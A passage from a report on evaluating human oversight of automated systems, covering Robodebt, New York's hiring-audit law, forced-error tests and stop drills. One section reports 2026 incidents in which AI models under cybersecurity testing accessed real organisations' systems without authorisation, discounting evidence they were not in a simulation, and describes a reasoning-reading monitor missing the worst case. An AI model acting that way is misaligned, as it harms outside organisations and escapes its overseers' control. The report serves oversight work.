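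Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. This resembles the moral crumple zones that Elish describes, although the operator really was distracted and had a better chance of preventing the death than the pilots and plant operators in Elish's cases had of preventing their accidents.

### The 2026 security tests

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems during tests that should have been sealed off. Developers run such tests before release to measure how well a model can attack computer systems, so the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that customers' versions have.

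An outside company had built the test environments. Each model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew about the open connection. Checking every route to the internet before the tests, or monitoring the logs while they ran, would have helped reveal the problem.

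Each run involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, according to Anthropic's September assessment, so there was plenty of time to intervene. But nobody stopped the runs, and at first nobody knew what had happened. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic concedes that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the records afterwards.

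Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. It searched 141,006 test runs and within two days found three incidents, the earliest from April. By the end of July it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In August, while preparing records for an outside investigator, it found a batch that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, dating from January. It then scanned about 481 million records, had a model review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no further cases of similar severity.

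Anthropic also changed its diagnosis. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. By September it thought the models had discounted strong evidence to the contrary and had been reckless. It also regretted making such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model wrote.

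When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the records of the first three incidents, one type that reads a model's reasoning missed the most serious case because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The check in Claude Code's auto mode, which does not receive the reasoning, would have blocked two of the three. The new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic built them after learning what to look for.

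People sometimes weakened an automated check. In separate work on its training environments, Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. This is a false override as this report uses the term, except that the reviewers overruled a monitor.

Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify before every test that the environment is isolated. Testers must also tell the model what is off limits, not only that it has no internet access, and monitor runs live with a system that can end them and alert a person. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate for an initial eight weeks. Until METR reports, the published account of these incidents comes first-hand from the company whose oversight failed.

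### Hindsight and selection

Investigators write case reports after they know the outcome. The 2014 legal advice on Robodebt looks decisive now, but officials receive many warnings, and investigators rarely count the ones that no harm followed. Identifying a missing check also doesn't prove that it would have worked. A second operator in the Uber car might have watched the road, but the two operators might also have distracted each other by talking.

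Inquiries also examine cases selected for the harm done, not offices where a caseworker quietly corrected the figures, so four disasters cannot show how often oversight fails. Anthropic's search is a partial exception because it looked for failures among a known number of runs, but the first search missed some.

### How a hiring tool can fall outside New York's law

Audits can avoid this problem if they start from all the systems that a law covers. New York City's experience shows how hard it can be to identify those systems.

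The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers automated tools that screen people for jobs or promotion. Enforcement began in July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Candidates who live in the city must receive notice at least ten business days before the employer uses the tool on them.

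The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules narrow this phrase to cases where an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's decision.

Suppose two employers buy the same tool. The first gives its score 40% of the weight and an interview and a CV 30% each, so the law applies. The second weights all three equally. Because no criterion outweighs the others, the law doesn't cover the tool as long as its score never overrules a person. The second employer doesn't have to have the tool audited or notify candidates, even though any bias in it is the same.

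A tool is not exempt just because a human makes the final decision. The city says, for example, that an employer that uses software only to screen CVs at an early stage needs an audit. Whether a tool is covered depends on how much influence the employer says its output has. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals who said they had relied on AI were no more likely than others to have followed it, so a sincere statement about a score's influence may be wrong. A recruiter who sees a low score first may also read the CV less generously, and a table of official weights would not show this.

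Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* had warned of this while the city was drafting the rules. The research institute pointed out that people usually make the final decision after a system has sorted and scored the applicants, and suspected that the rules would leave most scored applicants unprotected. In the SCHUFA case, by contrast, the EU's top court treated a score as the decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

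### What researchers and auditors could count

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) had 155 students look for the required documents as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among 391 employers. The 267 employers with open jobs in the city accounted for 14 of the audit reports and 12 of the notices.

The roughly 95% of employers without a published audit did not necessarily break the law. They may use no such tool, have decided that their tool is out of scope, have an audit they do not want to publish, or have hidden the report on their website. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Outsiders can count the employers that comply but do not know how many are required to do so.

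When they contacted employers, 26 replied and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit with a disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool. Another used such tools elsewhere but avoided them for jobs in New York.

The sample came mainly from employers that hire graduates of Cornell University, so it may not represent the rest of the job market. Because the students did not submit applications, they also could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

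In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours finding 116 bias audits published up to early November 2024. These audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. More than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants, but not all such software scores people, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show how many broke the law. New York City keeps no central collection of the audits, and some employers overwrote old audits by posting new ones at the same web address.

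The State Comptroller later audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published a report in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) is a law firm's summary of that report. The city department responsible had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

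The department relied on complaints, which works only if rejected applicants know that a tool scored them and know whom to tell. When state auditors called the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their test calls never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviewing employers and, where appropriate, having them demonstrate their tools, which would at least let inspectors see what recruiters see.

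### What a bias audit measures

The main figure in a New York audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. As a rule of thumb, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as possible evidence of discrimination. For tools that only give scores, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of a group that scores above the median. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool.

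Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but employers choose what to publish. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Before the study began, one employer had taken down a report with two ratios below 0.8.

Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data can also change the result. In the worked example in the city's rules, the tool selects 95 of 226 Black men and 215 of 412 white men, so the ratio of their selection rates is 0.806. The example leaves out 250 applicants whose sex or ethnicity is unknown. If just two of them were Black men whom the tool rejected, the ratio would fall to 0.798.

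Even a complete audit under the law only compares how groups fare when an employer uses the tool. It does not test whether recruiters notice unfair scores, correct them or make them worse, so an organisation could pass every audit without learning how often its recruiters detect such scores.

### Who takes part in design

Several of the failures above began with decisions that the affected people had no chance to discuss. Welfare recipients could have told the designers of Robodebt that casual work brings irregular pay. Researchers who study participation ask how often developers consult affected people and what those people can change.

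For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Yang and colleagues analysed published projects and interviewed 12 AI researchers and practitioners. They distinguish four degrees of participation: consulting people, including them, collaborating with them, and giving them ownership. Most projects were at the consulting end. Developers asked people for preferences or opinions on particular features, but seldom gave them a say in central decisions, such as what the system should do or whether to build it.

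In the benefits office, consultation might mean showing claimants two drafts of a refusal letter. Collaboration would mean deciding with them which kinds of income the software may classify on its own. Under ownership, a claimants' organisation could refuse the system. An agency could truthfully call any of these participation, so a reviewer should ask which decision changed as a result.

Interviews with 12 practitioners and experts about participation at commercial AI labs suggest why consultation is so common (Groves and colleagues, 2023, *Going public*). The interviewees described participation as expensive, scattered across teams and poorly rewarded, and some worried about exploiting the people who took part.

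Both studies are small, and interviewees who agree to talk about participation probably care about it more than their colleagues do. Published projects are also a selective sample, because teams that involved nobody have no participation to report. Actual influence may therefore be lower than these studies suggest.

### How organisations staff their oversight

There is little survey evidence on the people who oversee AI systems. Most surveys cover AI use in general or who is responsible for governance, and few cover how many cases a reviewer handles or how much time they have for each one.

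McKinsey's *The State of AI* (2025), a partial exception, surveyed 1,491 people in July 2024. Among those whose organisations used generative AI, 27% said that employees review all of its output before use, and a similar share said that employees check 20% of it or less. The question did not cover how well employees review the output. Reviewing everything may also be a poor policy if it causes the approval fatigue seen among users of coding agents.

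*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About two-thirds of the employees who used AI said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. Only 39% of respondents reported any training in AI. These people were mostly users rather than assigned overseers, but in many organisations nobody else checks the output.

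All these answers are self-reports, so a manager may describe the official policy instead of what happens when staff are busy, and employees can report only the mistakes they know about. McKinsey and KPMG sell advice on AI, so they have an interest in the subject, but no obvious reason to distort these figures. Showing that overseers meet the EU's future requirements will take better evidence, such as workload records, training results and tests with seeded errors.

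Governments also rely on self-reporting. A state audit of New York City's own use of AI, published in August, criticised the city for depending on its agencies to report which tools they have (City & State, 2026). The city replied that its annual list, published in March, contained a record number of tools. The increase could reflect better reporting or simply more tools, and finding out which would require a search that does not depend on the agencies' own reports.

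### Doubts among financial regulators

Banks have long checked automated models, and their supervisors have begun to question whether a human in the loop is the right safeguard. In February 2026, industry participants told the Bank of England that this safeguard was breaking down as firms used more AI. Jakubowski (2026), in *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales*, reports that they thought traditional model validation was under strain as generative systems and agents moved into core processes.

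In May, officials also expressed doubts about relying on a human in the loop. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, considered it more important to retain overall accountability. In the European expert group's terms, they would put more weight on people in command than on people in the loop.

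Other supervisors still expect a lot from the people closest to the system. In Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs' AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026), an official of the European Banking Authority said that explainability was a key concern, so that bankers can always tell customers and regulators how they are using AI. Herbert Swaniker, a technology lawyer quoted in the same article, said that banks must be able to show who is overseeing the risks, and that audit rights and assurance of performance matter even more when a bank hands whole processes to AI.

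These are opinions, not measurements, and firms that want to automate have a commercial reason to call human review impractical. Still, the officials' position is consistent with the experiments in which people approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and with the four cases in which people above the frontline made the important decisions. Accountability also has a weakness, because a named executive can be accountable for a lending model without knowing how often it wrongly refuses a loan. To suspend the model in time, she would need regular figures on its errors and on how many her staff catch.

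## Evaluation checkpoints from first proposal to retirement

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to test whether oversight meets legal requirements. An auditor can work through a checklist, or researchers can measure what overseers do when the system makes mistakes.

### Checklists and empirical tests

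A checklist turns a legal duty such as Article 14 into items that an auditor can tick. Langer and colleagues give three examples: the overseer has been made aware of the tendency to overtrust AI, has had adequate training, and has a stop button. An auditor could confirm all three from documents and a short visit.

The same three items could be true of an office where nobody catches any errors. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes software that Poland's employment offices used from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to override the software, so an auditor could have marked that item as met. But the advisers had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged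 or prohibited overrides.

An empirical test would have been more likely to expose this. In such a test, overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers count the errors they detect and the overrides they get right. In an experiment in the journal *Radiology* that the EDPS cites, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, however experienced they were, which a checklist item on their qualifications would not have revealed.

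Such tests are expensive because they need people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and a result from one workplace may not hold in another. Nobody has settled how often to repeat them, for example after every software update or change of staff. Some requirements also lack an agreed right answer to test against, because definitions of fairness can conflict.

Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an empirical test where the checklist gives no clear result. This saves money, but it would miss problems like those in the Polish case, where the checklist would have given a clear but misleading result. A better reason to test an item is that people could still come to harm when the answer is "yes". For example, documents are enough to show that an office keeps its logs for six months, but someone has to press the stop button to find out whether it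 works.

Langer and colleagues also warn that, in hindsight, an organisation can justify any form of oversight as the best possible one. It can prevent this by writing down the pass mark, and what will happen if the system fails, before the test begins.

### Tools that already exist

The EDPS's 2025 analysis lists 12 flawed assumptions about oversight, with a real case for each, and evaluators can turn many of them into tests. One is that a system will hand unusual cases to a person. An evaluator could submit claims in which the payslips contradict the declared income, and count how many the system refers to a person. Another is that explanations improve oversight. In a 2021 experiment by Jacobs and colleagues with 220 clinicians, wrong antidepressant recommendations with simple, easily understood explanations lowered the accuracy of the clinicians' choices. Tests of explanations should therefore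 include wrong recommendations.

In May 2026 the EDPS followed this with its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, a self-assessment for EU institutions. Several items require measurement as well as paperwork. Institutions should track error detection rates and override frequency, analyse a sample of decision logs, limit each operator's workload per shift, and periodically test how operators decide without the system. Operators should also have "stop-the-line" authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. The EDPS does not intend the checklist as a formal compliance test and sets no pass marks, so an institution could tick the item on measuring its detection rate even if the rate were 10%.

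AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, offers a way to measure that rate. Its non-binding guide to human oversight (AESIA, 2025) recommends that providers build a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs. The deployer uses this mode before release and when training staff, then analyses how they respond. The guide does not specify how many errors to plant or how many of them staff must catch.

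The Dagstuhl template, which Gaube and colleagues developed from their framework, helps an organisation decide whom to test and on what. Its users first describe the job, the AI system and its known failures, the people involved and how much discretion they have. They then record who does the real-time, systemic and compliance oversight, which tools those people use, and how they monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. One field covers failures of the oversight tools, such as a dashboard whose data arrive late.

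Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They found that completing it in depth requires both people who do the job and specialists in technology, governance and ethics. A completed template is a plan, so it cannot show that anyone carries it out well, but it gives evaluators specific claims to check. For example, if it names an analyst who should notice a rise in refusals, evaluators can simulate one in a copy of her dashboard and see whether she reports it.

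### Whether to plant errors in live work

AESIA would allow the forced-error mode only in test environments, because a planted error in live work could become a real one. The test environment should contain the same kinds of data and cases as the live system, and staff can return to it at any time after release.

Airport security uses Threat Image Projection, which adds realistic images of fictional threats to the X-ray pictures that screeners see during normal work, at unpredictable moments. Screeners learn immediately whether they caught the fictional threat. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends the technique for keeping people alert when real threats are rare, but gives no detection figures to show how well it works.

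Airports can do this because a missed fictional weapon hurts nobody. If a benefits office altered the recommendation on a real family's claim and the official missed the change, the family could lose its income. The EDPS checklist supports planting anomalies regularly where the test neither worsens operators' performance nor affects individuals.

An office could meet the condition about individuals by inventing a whole claim, placing it in the normal queue, and blocking any letter or payment that results. Anthropic's test of approval prompts was similar because approving the dangerous command did nothing. The condition about performance is harder to meet. Invented claims take time away from real ones, and Bainbridge's warning that operators stop trusting a system with artificial failures applies if the office invents many claims.

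Test environments should therefore be the default, with a few invented cases added to live work only where the office can guarantee that they have no effect. The live cases are useful because people probably check more carefully when they know they are being tested. If officials catch 80% of errors in the test environment but only 40% in the live queue, 40% is the better estimate of how many they catch in real claims.

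### Six checkpoints for an aid-granting system

The Spanish guides use the same hypothetical example, software that helps a public authority grant aid to families. As defined in AESIA (2025), the software predicts a family's short-term risk of social exclusion, determines whether the family qualifies and sets a range for the amount. It uses the application, reports from social services and primary care, and records such as tax and land registry data.

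The table follows this system through the six lifecycle stages. A dagger (†) marks elements from AESIA, the EDPS or Australia's Statement 10. The other elements, and the arrangement into six checkpoints, are a synthesis.

| Stage and question | Evidence | Who decides | What counts as failure | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose and requirements:** Should the system exist, and could a person check it? | Legal advice; alternatives; users' involvement†; a map from each risk to an oversight measure† | The head of the agency | The method is unlawful, or officials have nothing to check the output against | Refuse to build†, or build something narrower |
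| **Data and model development:** Would the model learn old mistakes? | A sample of past decisions that officials decide again; separate test data† | The provider's data lead and the agency's benefits expert, jointly | Old errors are common or fall mainly on one group | Correct or drop the data, or reconsider the purpose |
| **Testing before release:** Do officials using the system make better decisions? | A forced-error test†; a test of decision letters with families | A test lead from outside the project | Officials miss too many errors or add too many, or the system needs frequent correction† | Repair, narrow or reject |
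| **Introduction into use:** Can officials use their authority in a busy office? | Workload limits†; a small pilot; a timed stop drill | The head of operations, with a staff representative | Staff need permission to stop the system, or letters still go out afterwards | Delay until a repeat drill succeeds |
| **Operation:** Do officials still catch errors? | Logs of each proposal and final decision†; a sample of files†; repeated tests | An oversight team with the power to suspend | Detection falls below the pass mark, or a known error returns | Suspend the affected use and look for the root cause† |
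| **Change or retirement:** Does oversight work with the new version, and can staff work with none? | A review of oversight after each update†; a repeated test; work without the system† | The head of the agency, with the provider | Staff miss the new version's errors, or cannot decide claims unaided | Keep the old version, retrain staff, or postpone the switch-off |

### Purpose and data

The first checkpoint should catch a contradiction in the Spanish example. The guide that defines the system says the software directly determines access to the benefit and its amount. In the oversight guide, a public official validates each proposal and sets the final amount. A provider that followed the first description might build no screen for the official. The agency therefore has to settle who decides before anyone writes a specification. It cannot avoid the high-risk category by choosing the official,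 because the European Commission's examples of high-risk uses include a system that only recommends benefit decisions to a case handler.

The agency should then ask what an official could check each output against. He can compare an income figure with a payslip, but no document shows whether a family will fall into social exclusion next year. If his only evidence is the software's forecast, he faces what Bainbridge called an impossible task. The agency could leave out the forecast and commission software that only gathers records and calculates income.

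Refusal is a normal way to manage risk. AESIA's risk management guide (2025) lists avoiding risk by not starting an activity, or by ending one, alongside reducing, accepting or transferring risk. The decision-maker needs to be free to refuse, so this checkpoint is probably too late if the agency has already signed the contract or promised savings.

*Adopt a human-centred approach*, Statement 10 from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, adds two useful requirements for this stage. Agencies must map each oversight measure to the risk it is meant to reduce, which exposes risks that no measure covers. Depending on the use, they may also need to offer another channel, such as telephone or paper, to people who choose not to use the AI system. In the aid example, the paper channel would also keep some officials practised at working without the system.

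At the second checkpoint, the main concern is that the model learns from past decisions to grant or refuse aid. If officials used to misread seasonal income, the model will learn to do the same, and a benchmark built from the same records will score its mistakes as correct. Two officials could each reassess a few hundred old claims without seeing the original decisions. Where both disagree with the old decision, the record is probably wrong, and the team can check whether such errors are more common for some families than for others.

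Forecasts are harder to check, even after the event. AESIA wants officials to know how accurately the system predicts social exclusion, but aid is supposed to prevent exclusion. If a family receives money and stays out of poverty, the prediction may have been wrong or the aid may have worked. The agency cannot tell which from its records alone, which is another reason to question the forecast at the first checkpoint.

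### Testing officials and families before release

The third checkpoint should involve the officials who will do the job, working with their normal screens, workload and interruptions. Some should decide claims with the system and some without it, and the evaluator should also score the system alone, as in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled.

In AESIA's forced-error example, the software proposes an amount that does not fit the family's income and needs. The official must notice this, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the right range. The evaluator should score noticing and correcting separately. If an official notices nine of ten errors but corrects only five, a better calculator may help more than a warning about automation bias.

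The planted errors should resemble those the system makes, so they are best drawn from the model's mistakes on old claims, including the most harmful kind. An absurd amount, such as €90,000 for a family of three, would test only whether the official is paying any attention. The test should also include some cases where the software is right but looks wrong, because officials are prone to override these by mistake.

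Families should take part too, since they may know facts that officials cannot see. AESIA wants the system to explain in plain language why it refused a family and what conditions would have led it to accept. To test this, the agency could write letters for invented families, plant a factual mistake in each, and ask past aid claimants to find it and start an appeal. If most cannot, the agency should not count appeals as a safeguard.

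The EDPS adds that if a system needs frequent human intervention to work properly or avoid harm, it should not go into production until its developers have dealt with the risks. Having good officials to oversee it does not justify releasing software that gets one claim in five wrong.

### How many planted errors a test needs

Suppose the agency gives its officials 300 test claims, of which 30 contain a planted error, and they catch 24. The measured detection rate is 80%, but another 30 errors might have given a different result. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty:

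(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate (0.8), n is the number of planted errors (30), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 63% to 90%, so the officials might miss anywhere from one in ten such errors to more than a third. They would pass if the agency had required the lower end of the interval to be at least 60%, but fail if it had required 80%, even though they scored 80%.

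Supporting a more demanding claim requires testing officials on more errors. Suppose the agency wants to show, with 95% confidence, that officials catch more than 95% of errors. If their true rate were exactly 95%, the chance of catching all 59 out of 59 errors would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, which is below the usual 5% limit. With 58 errors the chance would be 5.1%, so the test needs at least 59.

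The test is strict because one miss fails it. Officials who catch 99% of errors would pass only about 55% of the time. Allowing one miss makes the test fairer to them, but the test must then include 93 errors to support the same claim.

These calculations treat each planted error as a separate piece of evidence. If ten officials each see the same three errors, the agency has 30 responses but only three errors, and a single error that is unusually hard to spot could decide the result. It is better to use many different errors and spread them across officials. The agency should also look at individual results, since the average can be 80% even when one official caught nothing.

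### Why false overrides belong in the test

An official who rejected every proposal would catch all 30 errors, so the evaluator also has to count how many correct proposals officials overturn.

Suppose the officials who caught 24 of the 30 errors also overturned 5 of the 270 correct proposals, a false override rate of 1.9%. If the live system is wrong in 2% of cases, that rate can be at most 1.6% for the officials to break even. At the measured rates, officials handling 10,000 claims would remove 160 errors and add about 181. If the agency reported only the 80% detection rate, oversight would look successful even though it had slightly increased the number of wrong decisions.

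The test is inconclusive because the Wilson interval for the false override rate, 0.8% to 4.3%, includes the 1.6% limit. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit, officials would have to review about 180 correct proposals without overturning any, or many more if they overturned a few. Correct proposals are therefore as important to the test's design as planted errors.

The break-even limit counts all errors equally, so an agency that considers a wrongful refusal five times as bad as an overpayment should give it five times the weight. Both of the officials' rates could also be higher in the test than at work, because 10% of the test claims contain errors, compared with 2% of real ones.

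### The stop drill and the first weeks

Officials who pass in a test environment may still lack the time or authority to intervene in a real office, as happened in Poland. At the fourth checkpoint, the agency therefore tests working conditions in the office. It could begin with one or two offices, much as medical researchers observe a few clinicians before a large trial, and ask officials to override some proposals while working to their normal targets. If a manager questions every override, the evaluator has found a problem that training will not fix.

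AESIA requires a way to deactivate the system immediately and a continuity plan for the service that depends on it. A stop drill tests both together. On an ordinary working day, without warning the staff on duty, the evaluator reports a serious fault, such as wrongful refusals of every family with a foster child. The evaluator then records:

- how long it takes someone to decide to stop the system, and whether that person asks for permission first;
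- how long it takes the software to stop after the command;
- whether letters and payments already in the queue still go out;
- whether staff can find the affected families and keep urgent payments going;
- who decides that the system may start again, and on what evidence.

The queue is most likely to surprise people, because the software may halt within a second while a separate mailing system still prints 300 refusal letters overnight. The evaluator should use invented claims for the letters and payments so that the drill does not delay any family's money.

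The EDPS checklist covers the conditions for sustaining this performance every day. Operators should have a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks while they oversee the system, and a formal way to resolve disagreements with each other or with a high-confidence system output. AESIA recommends that a person validate each action in high-risk uses, even when the volume is high. The evidence on reviewers and approval prompts suggests this works only if people get no more cases than they can really read, so a rising volume should trigger a new workload test.

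### Measures during operation

Once the system is running, AESIA wants the logs to record both the system's proposal and the person's final decision. An agency can easily count overrides from these logs, but the count alone doesn't show how good the oversight is. An external audit of VioGén, Spain's system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That rate could result if the system were wrong in 5% of cases and officers overrode only the wrong recommendations, and all of them, or if they overrode one recommendation in 20 at random.

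Review times and appeals have the same weakness.

| Measure | Reassuring explanation | Worrying explanation | What would help tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few overrides | The proposals are nearly always right | Officials accept them without reading | Planted errors |
| Short reviews | The claims are simple and officials are experienced | Nobody opens the income records | Detection rates for fast and slow reviews |
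| Few successful appeals | There are few wrongful refusals | Families do not know how to appeal, or the appeal body applies the same wrong rule | New decisions on refusals that nobody appealed |

Changes over time are ambiguous too. If overrides fall from 4% to 1% after an update, the model may have improved or its explanations may have become more persuasive. A long review may mean that the official read the file carefully or left it open while doing something else.

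The most informative routine check is to have a second official decide a random sample of claims again. This official should not see the software's proposal or the first decision, because either could influence the result. The EDPS describes a similar arrangement where two operators assess a case in parallel without knowing each other's decisions. The sample should include both granted and refused claims.

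Sampling takes a long time to measure detection, though. The EDPS checklist gives 10% of logs as an example sampling rate. If an office handles 1,000 claims a month and the system gets 2% wrong, the sample contains about two errors each month. It would take 15 months to collect 30, and the provider might have changed the model several times by then. Planted errors measure detection within days. The sample is still necessary because it can uncover kinds of error that nobody thought of planting.

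The EDPS also points out that sampling finds mistakes only after they have affected people and leaves everyone outside the sample unprotected. It suggests examining more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. An agency that does this should also keep a smaller, purely random sample, because otherwise it will miss errors that the system makes with high confidence.

The agency should also test the analysts who watch for patterns across files. In a copy of the data, an evaluator could lower the proposed amounts for single parents by 10% and measure how long the analysts take to notice.

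When a serious error gets through, the EDPS checklist calls for analysing its root cause rather than looking for someone to blame. If the official who approved a wrong refusal had 90 seconds to decide and no payslip on the screen, the agency should change the screen and the workload before it retrains the official.

### After an update and before retirement

According to the EDPS, an organisation should review its oversight whenever the system changes, because a change in the system's logic can make earlier staff training obsolete. Suppose the old version often misread seasonal income and officials learned to check for it. The new version reads seasonal income correctly but sometimes counts a grandparent's pension twice. Its overall accuracy is higher, yet officials may catch fewer of its errors because they are still checking seasonal income.

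A full test after every minor update would be excessive. The provider can run both versions on the same old claims and give the agency a list of the proposals that changed. If none changed and the screen is the same, a short check may be enough. If the update changes recommendations, explanations, confidence scores or the layout, officials need a new test with errors typical of the new version. The contract has to give the agency the right to keep the old version until they pass.

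Before retiring the system, the agency needs evidence that the service can continue without it. It therefore needs yearly tests of officials working unaided and a baseline from before the system was introduced. The EDPS checklist includes periodic tests of this kind.

Speed matters as well as accuracy. Suppose 400 claims arrive each day, and officials can decide 600 with the software but only 250 without it. Each day without the system would add 150 claims to the backlog, leaving 1,500 families waiting after ten working days. The agency would need extra staff, a simpler emergency procedure or a second system before it could switch the first one off. The result matters long before retirement, because such an agency also finds it hard to suspend an unsafe system.

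The agency should remain responsible for the system's decisions after closing it. It needs to keep the records families need for appeals and review continuing payments that the software helped set. If the final tests reveal an error, someone has to find the earlier claims that contain it.

### What small organisations can afford

A small town may object that it has five officials and no psychologist. Langer and colleagues take this concern seriously because uncertainty about compliance could discourage small businesses from using AI.

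Many offices can manage the staff time. A test with 300 claims at ten minutes each takes 50 hours, or ten hours for each of the five officials. Preparing good cases and analysing the results is harder. AESIA makes the provider responsible for building the forced-error mode. A provider with 40 municipal customers could prepare one set of test claims for all of them, and the towns could then pool their results to learn whether the screen and explanations work.

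Shared results cannot replace every local check, since one town may have twice the workload of another. But a stop drill, a look at the staff rota and a handful of test claims take little effort, and even a small test can reveal bad oversight. If officials catch three of ten planted errors, the Wilson interval for their detection rate runs from 11% to 60%, which is enough to reject a claim that they catch 80%. If they catch all ten, the lower end is only about 72%, so a test this small cannot prove that oversight is good.

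In its risk management guide, AESIA accepts that the depth of the work may depend on an organisation's resources, but asks for special attention to health, safety and fundamental rights. A town that uses software to sort its post can reasonably rely on a checklist. If the town wants software to recommend refusing aid but cannot afford to test its officials, it should not count them as protection against wrong refusals. It could instead let the software calculate income and leave refusals to people, share a tested service with neighbouring towns, or keep the old procedure.

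### When nobody can intervene in time

Some systems act before a person could respond. AESIA's other main example is an insulin pump, and its two guides again describe the human role differently. In one, the pump adjusts and delivers insulin automatically, while in the other, a doctor validates each dose before the patient receives it. A doctor may be able to approve a weekly plan, but not every overnight adjustment.

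The evaluator can settle the question by comparing the time from a wrong output to harm with the time overseers need to notice, decide and act. The EDPS checklist includes measuring operators' average reaction time, but the average can mislead. If overseers need 40 seconds on average but one response in 20 takes more than three minutes, a system that can cause harm within a minute will sometimes do so before they act.

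If people are too slow, the simplest remedy is to delay the system. The aid agency can hold refusal letters for two days with little harm, which gives officials time to act. Where delay would be dangerous, protection has to be in place beforehand. Gaube and colleagues suggest that systems may need guardrails before deployment if real-time oversight is infeasible. For the pump, this could mean a fixed maximum dose, an automatic response when the sensors disagree, and an alarm to the patient and doctor. Stopping the pump completely is not always safe, because a patient who goes without insulin for too long is also in danger.

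Doctors still approve the limits, specialists study patterns across patients, and a named person can withdraw the device. Evaluators should then use the planted errors to test the guardrails, by feeding false sensor readings to a pump that is not connected to anyone and checking whether it stays within its limits. The same applies to an AI agent that can send hundreds of emails before its user has read the first approval prompt. If neither a delay nor an automatic limit can keep the harm acceptable, developers should follow Bainbridge's advice not to build the system, ideally making that decision at the first checkpoint.
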